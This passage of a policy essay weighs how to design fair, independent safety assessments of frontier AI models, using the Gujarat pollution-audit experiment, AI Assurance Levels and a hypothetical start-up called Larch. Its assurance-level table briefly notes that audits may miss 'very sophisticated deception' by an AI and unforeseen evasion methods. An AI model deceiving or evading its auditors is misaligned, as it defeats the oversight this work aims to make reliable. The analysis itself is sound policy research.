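Excluding competitors would rule out many of the best experts, because they work for the labs or hold shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would forbid a lead auditor to own shares in the company under audit, but would let recent lab employees do narrow technical jobs under the lead auditor's direction. The ban on shares guards against leniency, but to guard against undue severity as well, it would have to cover shares in the company's competitors. Li reports that the people being discussed for senior posts at SAFA include David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capital investor. A public register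 of interests would let Larch check whether someone in such a post had a stake in one of its rivals.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor can also become a front for a subcontractor who does the work. They suggest that auditors personally sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

Labs can contribute what they know without helping to decide which models are dangerous. Any developer could submit test questions to an independent editor, who would choose among them and never tell the labs how a rival's model performed. Suppose the assessor treats a score above 50 on a hacking test as dangerous, and Larch's model scores 53. If the score falls to 44 without the questions from one of Larch's competitors, the editor should find out whether those questions measure a real danger or were chosen because Larch's model would score highly on them.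 When the assessor tests a lab's model, it should leave out the questions that lab wrote, because the lab may have prepared the model for them. A lab could get around these rules by submitting its questions through a friendly university, so contributors would have to disclose who paid for their work.

### Who pays: the pollution auditors of Gujarat

The assessor shouldn't depend on the developer for work either. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors could lose their licences for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile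 plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system. Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

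- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy, from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut these false passes by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms.

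Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance.

More frequent inspections alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, gave preliminary results from a second experiment, which raised government inspections from about two a year to about four. Inspectors cited more factories for violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly.

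The audit experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the college engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures far from definitive.

The same remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Engineers have standard ways to measure pollution in waste water, but two honest assessors can get different results from the same AI model, so a second test that disagrees doesn't prove that the first assessor cheated. AI also has few assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on outside safety tests of frontier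 AI, mostly at a handful of organisations. Choosing at random from three assessors would give much less protection than choosing from 42. In other industries, auditors often treat a client that provides 10 or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence, and an AI assessor with so few possible clients would struggle to stay below that.

The biggest difference is that the Gujarat auditors were too lenient, while Larch has to worry about an assessor that is too harsh. Making the assessor independent of Larch won't help if the assessor hopes for work from Larch's competitors. A central fund would deal with both problems only if no competitor could influence which assessors stayed on the list. The fund would also have to pay for repeat tests of models that failed, not just those that passed.

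Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources of funding, including insurers and an industry levy. An insurer loses money if an assessor understates a risk, but it may not mind if the assessor overstates one, since it can charge Larch a higher premium.

### How thorough the assessment was

Before acting on a finding, people need to know how much work went into it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are very poor.

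| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, test records and safety documents, with staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
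| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with constant monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, auditors could already work at AAL-1, and they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought the two higher levels might become possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the lead, so a small outsider would usually face less scrutiny than an incumbent. Their cost estimates are rough, and many of them work for organisations that test AI models and could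 gain from a rule requiring such tests.

The levels don't fit open-weight models well. Once Larch hands over its weights, the assessor can examine the model more closely than AAL-2 usually allows, but may know almost nothing about how Larch trained it. The assessor's report should state separately how well the assessor knows the model and how well it knows the company.

Proving that a model is dangerous also takes much less work than proving that it is safe. A few weeks of testing can show that a model is able to break into a network, if it does so in a test and another team reproduces the attack. If no attack succeeds in that time, the result is much weaker evidence of safety, because a better tester might have succeeded. A scheme could therefore require a repeatable demonstration of danger before anyone blocks a model. This would stop an assessor from failing Larch because he hadn't had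 time to rule out every danger, but it would let through some models whose dangers emerge later.

### What the developer can see and challenge

Larch can't prepare for a test, or show that an assessor misapplied it, without knowing the criteria. Before any developer submits a model, the scheme should publish what each test measures, how much each part counts and what score is too high. The assessor then can't move the pass mark after seeing whose model is close to it. The criteria also need to be specific, since a requirement for "appropriate safeguards" allows almost any verdict. One way to check whether criteria are specific enough is to give two teams the same results and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

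Publishing the test questions themselves would be a mistake, because developers could train models on them. Brundage and colleagues warn that in biology, the questions and answers may also contain information that shouldn't circulate widely. The assessor can keep the questions private but deposit a sealed copy with a court before testing begins, so that a judge can later check whether anyone changed them. Assessors can also plant distinctive text among the questions, which may later reveal whether a developer trained a model on them.

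A developer whose model fails should get written reasons, a decision by a fixed date and an appeal to people who didn't make the decision. Without these, a competitor's influence could stay hidden, as it did in the letter about Hydrolevel's boiler device. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft report, and would record its objections so that readers can see the auditor's answers. These steps take time and require experts. The evaluator may have to give the developer some reasons in confidence, because they explain how to carry out an attack.

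An assessor can evade a deadline by pausing it whenever it asks for more information. The rules also have to cover what happens if the assessor misses the deadline. Releasing the model automatically would be reckless if the weights might help someone attack hospitals. Instead, the rules could require the assessor to explain the delay to a judge and request each two-week extension.

### The mildest remedy that works

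An assessor that finds a danger should choose the mildest remedy that would address it. It might ask Larch to delay release while software companies fix the flaws its model can exploit, or to run the model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. This rule keeps a competitor from using a small risk to obtain a ban. But a mild remedy may fail, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. An agency can also disguise a ban as a series of short delays, so each extension should require new evidence.

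Going easy on minor violations can leave them uncorrected, as may have happened in Gujarat, India. The state's pollution regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where factories polluted more than ten times the legal limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues think this explains why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. AI developers might likewise ignore small dangers if they expected no consequences, so even a mild remedy must be unavoidable.

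### Help for small developers

If Larch takes in $20 million a year, an AAL-1 assessment would cost 1.5 to 3% of its revenue, and AAL-2 at least 5%. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups unable to undergo even a low-level audit might not launch their products. A levy on incumbents could pay for these audits. A 0.01% levy on a company with $47 billion in revenue would raise $4.7 million, enough for at least seven AAL-1 assessments. The scheme could also lend small developers computing time and someone to guide them through the paperwork. Large companies might set up small subsidiaries to collect the subsidy, so eligibility should depend on the whole group's revenue. Incumbents may also expect a say in how their money is spent, but they should not get one.

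Exempting small companies may miss a dangerous model, but with this help available, the scheme wouldn't have to burden them all. It could waive their fees and most of the paperwork but give every model above a low computing threshold a free screening test that takes a day or two. Only models that did unusually well on dangerous tasks would need a full assessment. This would also reduce the share of false alarms. A small risk remains because a quick test will still miss some abilities that a skilled attacker could draw out.

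### Confidentiality and expiry

An assessor needs to see some secrets that Larch's competitors shouldn't see. Companies negotiating a merger often use "clean teams", whose members can read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing the same in AI audits, with monitored computers and secure places to work. An engineer on loan from an incumbent could also agree not to work on a competing product for a year after seeing Larch's model, though labs would then lend fewer engineers. Confidentiality would go too far if an assessor found a flaw that several models share and told only one developer.

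Governments also need limits on how officials may use the information in incident reports, because without them a developer has a reason to disclose as little as possible. In November 2026, Australia announced that it would make frontier AI companies allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, though it hadn't settled which companies the law would cover. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't address such limits.

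Verdicts should expire when the facts behind them change. Brundage and colleagues propose that an approval lapse or go back for review if the developer makes a major change to the system. A failing verdict should expire too, so Larch should be able to ask for a new decision if somebody else publishes an equally capable model.

The scheme should expire after a few years unless an outside review supports renewing it, because those who benefit from it will resist ending it. An expiry date creates uncertainty for developers, and a useful rule could lapse because Congress was busy. Renewal can also become a formality, especially if the people running the scheme choose its reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want a separate organisation to inspect AI auditors, like the board the United States created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. That organisation could publish how long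 outsiders and incumbents waited for a verdict and how often each group failed.

### Larch under two schemes

Suppose Larch has grown to 60 people and spends $1.5 million a month. On 1 March, it finishes a model that writes software and hopes to publish the weights at the end of the month.

In one version of the story, three larger labs run the assessment scheme, and the big cloud companies won't host a model that it hasn't approved. An engineer on loan from one of the labs gets Larch's model to break into a small simulated network in three runs out of ten. The scheme also requires developers to monitor customers' accounts, which Larch can't do. On 15 April, Larch receives a short notice that its safeguards are inadequate. Nobody will explain which test it failed or what safeguards would be enough, and the next available appointment is on 1 July. By then, Larch has spent $6 million since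 finishing the model, the engineer has returned to her old job, and her employer has released a similar model. Larch gives up on open weights and sells itself to an incumbent. All of this could happen without anyone being dishonest, and with an accurate test result.

In the other version, the scheme has all ten features. Larch's model does well enough on the free screening test to need a full assessment. An official draws an assessor by lot from a list of organisations with no ties to Larch or its competitors, and a central fund pays. The assessor runs the weights on its own machines, removes the refusals and also gets three break-ins in ten runs. It then tests the best open-weight model already available, which succeeds once in ten runs.

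On 24 March, Larch receives a draft report with recordings of the tests. Its engineers notice that in two of the successful runs, the model found a password that the testers had left in a file by mistake. A second assessor corrects the test and runs each model 50 times. Larch's model succeeds nine times and the older one six times, a difference that could easily be chance. But Larch's model also finds a flaw in a widely used program, which the older model did not find. The assessor asks Larch to wait two weeks while the program's makers fix the flaw, and Larch publishes the weights on 28 April. The four-week delay costs Larch about $1.5 million, and the fund pays for two assessments.

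The fairer scheme could also have ruined Larch. If the model had broken into well-defended networks in most runs, and no comparable model was available to download, the assessor would have been right to stop the release. Larch could still have offered the model through its own servers with suitable safeguards, and its investors could have read the assessor's reasons and decided whether to keep funding the company.

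### How four proposals score

The table applies the ten checks to Hassabis's plan, SAFA, the FRONTIER Act and the bill that Anthropic drafted in October 2026. "Unknown" means public accounts don't give enough detail to judge. Federal bills to make such safeguards compulsory had not become law when the lawyer Jonathan Tam surveyed them in *United States*, but Illinois had already passed a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028.

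| Check | Hassabis's plan | SAFA as reported | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on capability | Yes | Yes, with benchmarks still to come | No, it uses computing power and company size | Unknown |
| Same test for incumbents, including internal models | Partly: same test, but internal use unclear | Unknown | Yes: the largest developers have the strictest duties, which cover internal use | Unknown |
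| No competitors in the verdict | Partly: a mostly independent board | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Developer neither chooses nor pays the assessor | Partly: a single body, but with industry funding | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Published criteria | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: verifiers propose their own methods | Unknown |
| Reasons, deadlines and appeal | Partly: up to 30 days for a first review, but no appeal described | Unknown | Partly: a hearing and a court, but only after a suspension begins | Partly: reportedly needs a court order to stop a model |
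| Mildest remedy that works | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: corrections come first, but an emergency order needs no prior technical assessment | Unknown |
| Help for small developers | None described, but weaker models are exempt | Unknown | None described, but most small developers are exempt from verification | Unknown |
| Protection of confidential information | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: published reports leave out sensitive parts | Unknown |
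| Expiry and outside review | Partly: federal oversight, but no expiry described | No government oversight, and other review unknown | Partly: yearly review of the verifier market, and emergency orders expire | Unknown |

Some gaps matter much more than others, so counting the marks would be misleading. The FRONTIER Act's clearest failure is that it lets developers choose and pay their verifiers. The false passes in Gujarat suggest that the resulting leniency towards incumbents could be serious. Congress could fix this by assigning verifiers by lottery and paying them from a central fund, without changing much else in the bill. For Larch, the most worrying gap in Hassabis's plan is the lack of an appeal.

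An entry marked unknown doesn't count as a failure. Anthropic's June framework describes thresholds and evaluators, but the October bill may differ from it. Li reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted whether bodies like SAFA solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create them just to answer public concern. SAFA's founders could respond to that doubt, and fill in most of SAFA's column, by publishing a charter before it accredits its first auditor.
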